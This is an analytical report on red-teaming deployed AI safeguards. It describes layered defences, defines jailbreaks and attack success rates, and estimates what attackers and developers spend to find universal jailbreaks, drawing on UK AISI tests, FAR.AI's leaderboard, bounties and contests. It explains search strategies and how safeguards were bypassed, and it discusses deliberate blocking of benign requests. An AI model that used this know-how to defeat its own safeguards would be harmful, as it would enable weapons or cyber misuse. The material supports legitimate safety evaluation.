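# The cost and information value of red-teaming deployed AI safeguards

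## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the people who test them

Companies that offer large AI models to the public fit them with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help, especially with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Safeguards sometimes fail, and people find out where by attacking them. A probe is one attempt to get past a safeguard, by anyone and for any purpose. Red-teaming is authorised probing to find weaknesses so that the developer can assess and fix them. Criminals probe the same systems without permission and don't report what they find to the developer.

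Every major developer already claimed to do some red-teaming when Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published its discussion paper *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* in 2024. But Ofcom found no clear consensus on how to do it, what resources it takes or what it should lead to.

### One request, five places to stop it

Suppose a stranger opens an account with an AI company and asks its best model to find an undiscovered flaw in widely used server software and write code that exploits it. OpenAI has described in some detail what would happen next with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and Anthropic has done the same for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

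The first check is on the user's account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, through which security professionals can verify their identity and get help that other users cannot. The ordinary rules apply to users who have not applied. If OpenAI has already assessed an account as higher risk, stricter rules apply, and the model refuses most dual-use work (work that serves both attackers and defenders) that it would do for other users. The account check seldom stops a request by itself, but mostly determines how strict the later checks are.

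Next, a classifier checks the request. A classifier is a smaller automated system that blocks requests or answers it flags as harmful. OpenAI runs a fast one on every conversation that checks only whether the topic is cybersecurity or biology and chemistry, and a second, more thorough monitor then checks anything it flags. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the user is notified and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

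If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse, as developers train it to do with feedback from human or AI raters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, describes this training as the first line of defence but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. It reports that separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable models. The "probes" in the title are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, not attempts to break in. In biology, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two layers are less likely to fail on the same request.

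The fourth check runs while the model is still writing its answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI watches the model's internal activity and pauses the text being sent to the user if the pattern suggests harmful content. A separate check then decides whether the content is harmful, and the answer either stops or resumes. The more careful monitor mentioned above also runs at this point. It places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

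Anything that gets past these safeguards still leaves a record. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross its risk thresholds to automated and sometimes human review, and may restrict or ban them. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes this change as having "real costs for us with customers". Later review cannot take back an answer the user already has, but one answer may not be enough. For biological weapons, OpenAI's safeguards rest on the hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and each step is another chance to catch the account.

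Anthropic calls this layering defence in depth. The layers could stop nearly every harmful request if it didn't matter how many harmless ones they also blocked. These blocked harmless requests are called false positives, and they are hard to avoid because a professional hired by the software's maker to test it might type the same words as the stranger. For this reason, Anthropic classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use". The legitimate request differs from the criminal one only in who is asking and with whose authorisation, and Anthropic aims to block both until it has better ways to establish this.

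It also blocks some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) similarly warned before Astra's release that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. So a developer can nearly always add some protection, but doing so makes the model less useful to honest users.

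### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the research, put this formally. Take a harmful request $P_{harm}$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker transforms it into another prompt, $P_j = T(P_{harm})$, and receives the response $R = M(P_j)$. The jailbreak succeeds if

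$$Judge(R, P_{harm}) = true,$$

that is, if the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge compares the response with the original and not with the transformed prompt, because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

The formula doesn't specify whether $M$ is the bare model or the whole system with its classifiers, and the two can give very different results. The jailbreak scores in Astra's system card measure the model alone, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in production, whereas OpenAI's red-teamers attacked the model and its safeguards together. The formula also needs a judge whom everyone accepts, and in practice there may be none. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

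A jailbreak's breadth matters as much as whether it works. A narrow jailbreak unblocks little beyond one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information out of a model over the many exchanges a harmful project needs, which is different from getting it to say one toxic thing once.

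There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". Anthropic uses the word only for a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, has drafted a rating scheme that grades scope from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a method scores three if it works, without redesign, in at least two entirely unrelated categories of cyberattack. A method could meet one of these thresholds but not the other, so a claim that testers found "no universal jailbreak" means little unless they say which threshold they used.

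Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. With $n$ requests,

$$ASR = \frac{\text{number of requests for which } Judge = true}{n}.$$

The attack success rate is convenient but leaves out a lot. Xu and colleagues object that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses, which call for different repairs, and that an attack with a high rate may not work consistently when repeated. The rate per attempt also doesn't show how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but a low success rate per attempt can still go with a high success rate per attacker. In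 its tests with repeated attempts, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

Tests also differ in whether their attacks are static, meaning fixed in advance, or adaptive, meaning the attacker changes them in response to how the target reacts. Static attacks make models easy to compare, since every model faces the same prompts, but they become outdated and are not neutral. OpenAI used attacker models to write its static set to defeat earlier GPT models, and it cautions that the earlier models' low scores on the set do not represent their behaviour in ordinary use. Adaptive attacks come closer to what a determined person would do, but Ofcom says their results are hard to compare because testers tailor each exercise to its target. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that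 Anthropic has since argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. That argument supports adaptive testing even though its results are harder to compare.

### Who probes, and what they can see

OpenAI's internal red-teamers aim to find the serious jailbreaks before anyone else does. Unlike outsiders, they can read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it answers) and the internal policies behind the safeguards, so they can often tell why an attack failed and what to change.

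Contractors see somewhat less. Four private organisations tested Astra through a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had caused a block, and OpenAI asked them for complete records of their attacks so it could reproduce and fix the flaws. Contractors work for the company whose product they attack, which gives them a reason to find flaws and perhaps also to stay on good terms with the company. Some test for more than break-ins. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, written for the contractor Scale AI, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) also count it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request.

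Governments test AI safeguards in at least two ways. UK AISI works with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix flaws in their safeguards, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested successive versions of Fable 5's safeguards. Both bodies want flaws fixed and an independent view of how much protection the safeguards provide. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, instead tested consumer chatbots covertly at a senator's request, as Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* recounts. Covert testers learn what an ordinary customer could obtain, but little about why.

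Bounty hunters and independent researchers mostly have ordinary access too. Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic, for example, takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes. Hunters want the reward and the credit, while researchers want something to publish and can make comparisons that no single developer is well placed to make. FAR.AI, a research organisation, attacked several companies' models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) to rank their safeguards by what an attacker would have to spend.

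Criminals see only the answers, refusals and block notices that the product shows any customer. Xu and colleagues call this black-box access, as opposed to white-box access to the model's internals. An attacker with black-box access can still revise a prompt after each refusal, or practise on a different model first. An attacker may also need only one working method, while the developer would like to know about all of them.

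### What probing costs and what it teaches

Money is the easiest cost to count. It covers fees for using the model, computation for automated searches, and wages or bounties. Skilled time is harder to count because an hour of an experienced tester's work is not equivalent to an hour of a beginner's. Davies, whose team had two years of practice, reports how long the team needs to break a model and calls this a "pretty rough metric".

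Access is harder for criminals to get than for authorised testers. Staff have it through their jobs and contractors by agreement, but a criminal has to open accounts and, for the least restricted versions of a model, pass an identity check or take over the account of somebody who has passed one. Criminals also risk detection, which authorised testers can ignore. A criminal whose probing triggers a monitor may lose the account, and may also reveal to the developer the method they were trying to perfect.

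Published figures usually cover the first of these costs, sometimes the second, and rarely the other two. The most useful figure is the cost to jailbreak, which is the expected spending needed to find a first universal jailbreak with a stated search method. The method must be stated because a more efficient one lowers the cost even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

Probing a model's safeguards produces two kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of a specific flaw, such as a method that gets the model to help with a particular harmful task. A developer can repair the flaw and try the same method on later models to make sure that the weakness has not come back, as OpenAI did with Astra, but a criminal can use it immediately. The second is a better estimate of the safeguards' overall strength, which informs larger decisions, such as whether to release a model, whom to give access to, or,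 for a criminal, which company's model to attack. Testers who find no flaws still improve this estimate, because they learn something about how hard flaws are to find. Both kinds of knowledge go out of date, the first when the developer repairs the flaw and the second whenever either side changes its methods.

The two sides' costs may not be comparable, since a dollar figure for a laboratory with full access and one for a criminal with a throwaway account may cover different things. A low cost also doesn't make a search worthwhile, so when is finding a flaw, or getting a more precise estimate, worth the money? And since anyone who has a jailbreak can use it, does testing help the people who repair safeguards or the people who want to get past them?

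## What it costs an attacker to find a jailbreak

Researchers have measured the effort of finding a universal jailbreak in experts' working hours, model fees, and computation. These measures can't be converted into one another, because each leaves out something that another counts. For one model, GPT-5.6, the hours and the fees even suggest opposite conclusions about how hard a jailbreak is to find.

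### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long the institute's own red-teamers took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes and the later one more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

The experts found and applied an already public method in the first case but had to develop a new one in the second. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time the original inventor spent, and the 40-fold difference is partly because inventing a method takes longer than looking one up. The increase is still real progress, because a safeguard that holds against every published method stops anyone who can only copy existing attacks. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop an attack like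 the second one.

The time a jailbreak takes varies almost as much within a single model. Davies reports that his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. He attributes these gaps to what companies choose to invest in rather than to the models' capability. In a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's score on a standard science benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack ($R^2 = 0.097$). The gap between domains is arguably better evidence for Davies's view, since the model is equally capable in both. But that gap may exaggerate how much harder companies have worked on biology, because a category of request with few innocent uses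 is easier to block without annoying honest customers.

Cyber requests have many innocent uses, and UK AISI's experts have repeatedly bypassed the safeguards on them. The Decoder reported that they took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the version UK AISI attacked, which may not be the one customers got.

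UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds. It reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI, OpenAI changed the system, and UK AISI attacked it again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the launch in July 2026, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without reducing its performance. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

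OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, but doesn't report how many hours it takes to find a jailbreak. OpenAI reports that on its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and Sol refuses 59%. Astra therefore fails to refuse about a fifth as many requests as Sol, so attackers making independent attempts would need about five times as many. But experts learn from each refusal, so a refusal rate can't be converted into hours.

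An hours figure also doesn't account for the access the experts had. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI could read the policies' exact wording and the reasoning of the monitor that judged its requests, and could see the classifiers' labels in real time, none of which real attackers can do. In earlier joint work on biological safeguards, OpenAI also provided versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off certain protections so that testers could attack the others separately. An equally skilled outsider would presumably need longer, but the published hours don't show whether that means twice as long or fifty times as long.

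The hours also leave out the experts' years of practice. Davies says his team comes up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If the team had become better at finding jailbreaks by the time it tested the second system, the 40-fold rise understates how much the safeguards improved.

Each figure is the length of one search by one team, and searches involve luck. If success is equally likely at every moment of a search, the time to a first success follows an exponential distribution. A single success after six hours is then compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from 1.6 to about 237 hours. The six hours for GPT-5.5 is therefore a weak estimate on its own. The GPT-5.6 result is vaguer but stronger evidence, because UK AISI repeated the search after each repair and succeeded every time.

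### Replacing the expert with a procedure

Nobody can exactly repeat an expert's six hours on another company's model, so FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed procedure and adds up the cost. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand, for a total of 1,500 static candidates.

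The targets were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests ask for technical details with little legitimate use, and half openly state a harmful purpose. A candidate counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the requests (54 of 72) in at least one domain.

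Trying every candidate on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. Timm and colleagues instead used a filter with three stages:

1. Every candidate faces 8 requests in each domain and advances in that domain if it works on at least 4.
2. The survivors face 24 different requests from the same domain and must again succeed on at least half.
3. Whatever is left faces all 72 requests and must reach 75%.

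The first stage takes only 60,000 attempts per model and rejects few effective candidates. A candidate that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 of 8 requests, while one that works 25% of the time has an 11% chance. Nearly all the later testing therefore goes to candidates that might pass.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Total spending on the search averaged $58 per jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini, or roughly $3,700 and $5,000 overall. Neither the random nor the expert-built candidates produced a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

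The expert's judgement made a large difference on the two weaker models. Of the 500 hand-built candidates, 77% were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. An attacker with the same experience could expect to succeed on Grok on the first or second try. But the expert seems to have made attacks on existing weak points more effective without finding new ones, since the hand-built candidates did well in the same domains as the random ones (the rank correlation was 0.93). The $58 excludes the expert's wages and the cost of building the toolkit.

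The grading was also imperfect. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed. Timm and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with human labels on 600 answers and found that the graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the true successes. The missed successes matter because the threshold for a jailbreak to qualify was 75%. If the graders missed successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% and only just qualify. In biology they missed a third of the successes, so the same jailbreak would score about 67% and not qualify.

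Jailbreaks that the graders missed may partly explain why the study found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini. But the misses can't be spread evenly, because ten expert-built candidates passed in biology on Grok 4.3, the previous version. Grader misses are less likely to explain the results for the two strongest models. Human labellers found no true jailbreaks in a random sample of 200 answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which belong to the same two developers' earlier generation.

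The 75% threshold also excludes an attacker who wants one particular answer. When the researchers asked each of the 180 technical questions ten times with no jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for one, a cyber question. For those questions, the attacker's only cost is the fee for asking a few times.

### The price of the first success

An average of $58 per jailbreak is not what an attacker should expect to spend, because the attacker can stop at the first one. It also treats ten slight variations on one idea as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore calculate a second measure, which comes closer to the cost to jailbreak as defined earlier. They imagine an attacker who takes candidates in random order, tries each on a few requests, tests the promising ones at length and stops when one passes. For a given model and domain, the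 expected spending is

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \left[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K_{stat} - K_1)\right] \times \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v} \times \frac{N_{ind}}{N_{eff}}.$$

The first factor, $\bar{c}$, is the average price per attempt. It depends on the length of the prompt and the answer and on what the developer charges. A model with longer answers or higher prices therefore costs more to jailbreak, even if its safeguards are no better.

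The bracketed term is the average number of samples per candidate. Every candidate gets a short screen of $K_1 = 8$ attempts, and the share $\bar{s}$ that pass go on to a full test of $K_{stat} = 103$ attempts. The researchers chose 103 because it is the smallest sample that can distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with a 5% chance of accepting the weaker candidate and an 80% chance of recognising the stronger. If 5% of candidates pass the screen, the average is $8 + 0.05 \times (103 - 8) = 12.75$ samples.

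The third factor is the number of candidates the attacker tries. $|V|$ is the size of the pool, and $w_v$ is the estimated chance that candidate $v$ passes both the screen and the full test. In a pool of 1,000 whose weights add up to 20, the attacker can expect to try 50 candidates. The researchers discount success rates below 90%, so a candidate that just meets the 75% threshold gets a weight of a little over a third.

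The last factor corrects for near-duplicates. For every pair of candidates, the researchers divide the number of building blocks they share by the number that either contains, ignoring blocks common to the whole pool. This gives an overlap $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The correction is

$$\frac{N_{ind}}{N_{eff}} = \frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{w}}{\sum_v w_v^2},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights and $\mathbf{R}$ the table of overlaps. If $n$ successful candidates have equal weights and every pair overlaps by $\rho$, this simplifies to $1 + (n-1)\rho$. Candidates with nothing in common give a factor of 1, and $n$ identical ones give a factor of $n$, so the attacker pays as if there were only one to find.

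With invented numbers, suppose an attempt costs $0.02, each candidate takes 12.75 samples on average, the attacker goes through 50 candidates, and the redundancy factor is 2. The cost is

$$0.02 \times 12.75 \times 50 \times 2 = \$25.50.$$

An attacker who skipped the screen and gave every candidate the full 103 samples would pay about eight times as much.

The redundancy factor is the most debatable part of the formula. If an attacker drew at random from this pool, the first success would take equally long to find whether or not the successful candidates were alike. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, who may not have thought of the one idea that all the successful candidates depend on. The factor raises the estimate above the cost of searching this pool, most of all when a model has one weakness in many versions.

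Timm and colleagues obtained these prices for the first universal jailbreak, with and without the short screen:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
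| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

The screen changes only how the attacker spends money, but it cuts the price of finding a jailbreak by a factor of about 5 to 11. A screen of a single attempt achieves most of the saving, cutting the median price across domains from $925 to $129 for Grok and from $3,300 to $323 for Gemini.

Mixing the two measures causes confusion. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's public summary, prices a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, while the table above lists $206 for the same model and domain. Both are correct, because $24 is the average across all the cyber jailbreaks found and $206 is the estimated cost of finding the first one. The summary also says $58 is enough to get harmful information out of Grok "across every domain we tested". The study doesn't support this, because it found no universal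 biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and the $58 average counts any jailbreak that works in at least one domain.

### The $14,200 bound

Timm and colleagues report the cost to jailbreak Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as "more than $14,200" in all five domains. When no candidate succeeds, the weights add up to nearly zero and the formula gives an infinite price, so they replace the sum with $-\ln(0.05)$, or about 3. This is the statisticians' rule of three. If more than about 3 in every $n$ candidates worked, $n$ failures in a row would have less than a 5% chance. For a pool of 1,000, the attacker would therefore have to try at least 333 candidates on average.

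This reasoning can produce a lower bound, but the bound should vary with the model and with whether the attacker screens candidates first. The price per attempt should differ between Anthropic's model and OpenAI's. The number of attempts should differ far more, since a candidate that fails the screen uses 8 and one that goes straight to the full test uses 103. Yet the bound is $14,200 for both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without the screen, and also for Grok 4.5 and Gemini in biology.

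With 1,000 candidates, no redundancy correction and almost nothing passing the screen, a bound of $14,200 implies a price per attempt of about $5.30 for the attacker who screens and about $0.41 for the one who doesn't. Both attackers pay the same fees to the same developer, so the two prices can't both be right. Changing the screen's settings lowers the bound by the same amount for both models, to $12,500 at the lowest. The pattern looks like a single ceiling applied to every empty cell, though Timm and colleagues do not explain it.

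The $14,200 is therefore best read as meaning that the search failed, not as a measured price. FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than hundredfold spread depends on this figure. Its public summary compares $58, a simple average, with more than $14,000, a bound from the first-success formula. When both sides use first-success prices, the ratio is between 69 and 139 for Grok and between 24 and 46 for Gemini. The ranking is much more certain than the ratio, because the same search produced 63 successes, 18 successes and none, and the order held at every setting the researchers tried.

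The dollar prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without it, the figures are useful for comparing how hard models are to jailbreak, but not as absolute prices. The figures exclude salaries and accounts lost to detection. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, whereas UK AISI's experts look for jailbreaks whose answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

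### Computation

When a program searches for jailbreaks, researchers can count the computation it uses. The simplest summary is the computation per success, which is the average computation per run divided by the share of runs that succeed. Suppose a program uses 2 GPU hours per run (a GPU hour is an hour's work by one of the processors that AI models run on) and finds a jailbreak in 5% of its runs. The computation per success is $2 / 0.05 = 40$ GPU hours. The calculation has to include the failed runs, because leaving them out would make the figure 2 GPU hours.

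An average of 40 hours does not mean that attackers with less are safe to ignore. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one success with a budget of $B$ hours is

$$P(B) = 1 - (1 - p)^{B/c},$$

where $c$ is the effort per run and $p$ the chance that a run succeeds, with $B/c$ rounded down to whole runs. In this example, nearly 10% of attackers would succeed within 4 GPU hours and 64% within 40. It would take 118 hours to bring the chance to 95%.

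A second program might need 20 hours per run but succeed half the time, which also averages 40 hours per success. An attacker with 4 hours couldn't finish one run, while one with 40 hours would succeed 75% of the time. The first program is the bigger threat for a developer worried about many casual attackers, and the second for one worried about a few well-funded groups. To see this difference, a developer needs the whole curve of risk against computation, because the average time per success is the same for both programs.

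OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card includes a curve of this kind. OpenAI tested the model against attackers that adapt during a conversation, and the curve shows how often the model resists them as their budget grows. OpenAI expects the results to be noisier at high budgets, because there the model has to withstand every scenario and the automated grader has to judge every one correctly. The curve covers only the model, so it doesn't show what budget an attacker would need to break the whole system.

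OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of the whole system. That equals about 80 years of running a single A100. OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found or how much effort each took, so the GPU hours per jailbreak can't be calculated.

It does report how OpenAI's best jailbreak performed on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak, so the attack hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after further repairs. If each attempt at a task costs the same, the cost per completed task was about eight times as high with the first safeguards as with none. After the repairs, there is no finite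 cost per completed task because the model completed none. Like FAR.AI's empty cells, a success rate of zero shows that this attack no longer works, but not how much the next one would cost.

To justify its focus on universal jailbreaks, OpenAI also argues that harmful cyber work takes dozens or hundreds of turns, and that the attacker's cost "increases exponentially" if every turn needs its own jailbreak. This is true if the safeguard ends the session or closes the account after a failure, but not if it only refuses and lets the user try again. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of getting through each of 50 turns. If one failure means starting over, only $0.9^{50}$ of attempts, about 1 in 194, will reach the end, and each further turn multiplies the expected number of restarts. If the attacker can retry the failed turn, 50 turns take about 56 tries on average, and the number of tries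 rises in proportion to the length of the task.

### Why GPT-5.6 looks both strong and weak

FAR.AI tested 1,500 candidate jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July 2026, a few days after OpenAI published the model's system card, and none was universal in any domain. In the weeks before, UK AISI's experts had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, $14,200 would pay for 71 hours of an expert's time, and UK AISI often seems to have needed far less time than that.

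The repairs explain some of this. UK AISI attacked pre-launch versions, whereas FAR.AI attacked a version in which OpenAI had already worked on the reported jailbreaks. But OpenAI had also made repairs after the earlier rounds, and UK AISI still got through in the next round.

The method of search probably matters more. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, though they say static attacks tend to plateau against the most robust models, where adaptive ones can be particularly effective. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the leaderboard, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says it is deliberately not the hardest possible test. The researchers omitted adaptive attacks because an adaptive search has to query the live model repeatedly, which they couldn't afford for thousands of candidates and hundreds of requests. An attacker who wants one jailbreak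 for one model doesn't have to pay for a search on that scale.

UK AISI's experts could also see into the safeguards, which FAR.AI could not, and the two teams had different goals. FAR.AI sent single messages, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and graded the text replies. UK AISI wanted a model that would keep working through a long hacking task. The evidence doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the gap, because no test has varied one while holding the others fixed.

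GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern. UK AISI's experts broke a version of it in six hours, but when FAR.AI tried its candidates on the model at the end of June, none produced a universal jailbreak. These results cover only two models, but they suggest that a safeguard can block everything an attacker could assemble from public sources and still fail against a skilled team that adapts.

The FAR.AI price therefore applies to someone with known methods and little skill, for whom GPT-5.6 Sol is a much harder target than Grok 4.5. UK AISI's hours apply to a practised team with inside information. A skilled criminal with an ordinary account falls between the two, and neither measure gives that attacker's cost.

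## What it costs a developer to look for one

A developer can pay people by the hour to attack its safeguards, or offer a prize and pay only those who succeed. Companies announce their prizes, so prizes are the best-documented cost, though probably one of the smaller ones.

### Prizes

The fullest figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a test of prototype classifiers at Anthropic. The company had trained them on conversations that a model wrote from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. It challenged outsiders to find one jailbreak that would get the guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 people who applied, and 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval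 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each.

An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports included answers to all ten questions at that level. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the attack worked only because users still received a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. This was a programming error that testing the classifiers alone would have missed.

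Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got answered, and paid $95,000 in all, or about $20 per hour of participants' time. At an assumed expert wage of $200 an hour, the same time would have cost $944,000, although many participants were not experts. The bounty was cheap because participants who found no jailbreak were not paid, so they carried most of the risk of a failed search.

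In February 2025 Anthropic opened a similar test to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post accompanying the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Four people got the model to answer all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes and paid $55,000, or about $15 for each hour participants spent.

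*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounty results for four successive versions of the classifiers, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. It counts a jailbreak as a high-risk finding if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk findings | Attempts per finding | Computation (last generation = 100) | Share of traffic refused |
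|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the production version produced one high-risk finding and no universal jailbreak. But a single finding is weak evidence that this version is the strongest of the four. If it had been no better than the last generation, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 findings on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

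A bounty also draws only on the people who enter it. No entrant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

OpenAI has raised the reward it offers for biology jailbreaks. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000, extended the bounty to GPT-5.6 and made it a continuing private programme. It gave no reason for the increase. Hunters may have wanted more money for a harder search, or OpenAI may have placed a higher value on learning about jailbreaks for a more capable model.

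How well a $25,000 prize pays depends on who is searching. If a jailbreak took a crowd of hunters 1,736 hours in total, as Anthropic's one high-risk finding did, the prize would come to about $14 an hour. A team that needed 7 hours, roughly what UK AISI's experts spent on the harder of their two biology searches, would earn more than $3,500 an hour. Since the prize would pay a few specialists far more per hour than a crowd, a developer that wants those specialists may do well to approach them directly.

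### Contests

Developers can also share the cost of a search. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest with UK AISI, in which people tried to make 22 AI models break their rules. The models acted as agents, meaning that they could use simulated tools as well as chat. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, and paid $171,800 in prizes to 161 people. The prize money comes to

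$$\frac{\$171{,}800}{1{,}800{,}000} \approx \$0.095 \text{ per attempt}, \qquad \frac{\$171{,}800}{62{,}000} \approx \$2.77 \text{ per success}.$$

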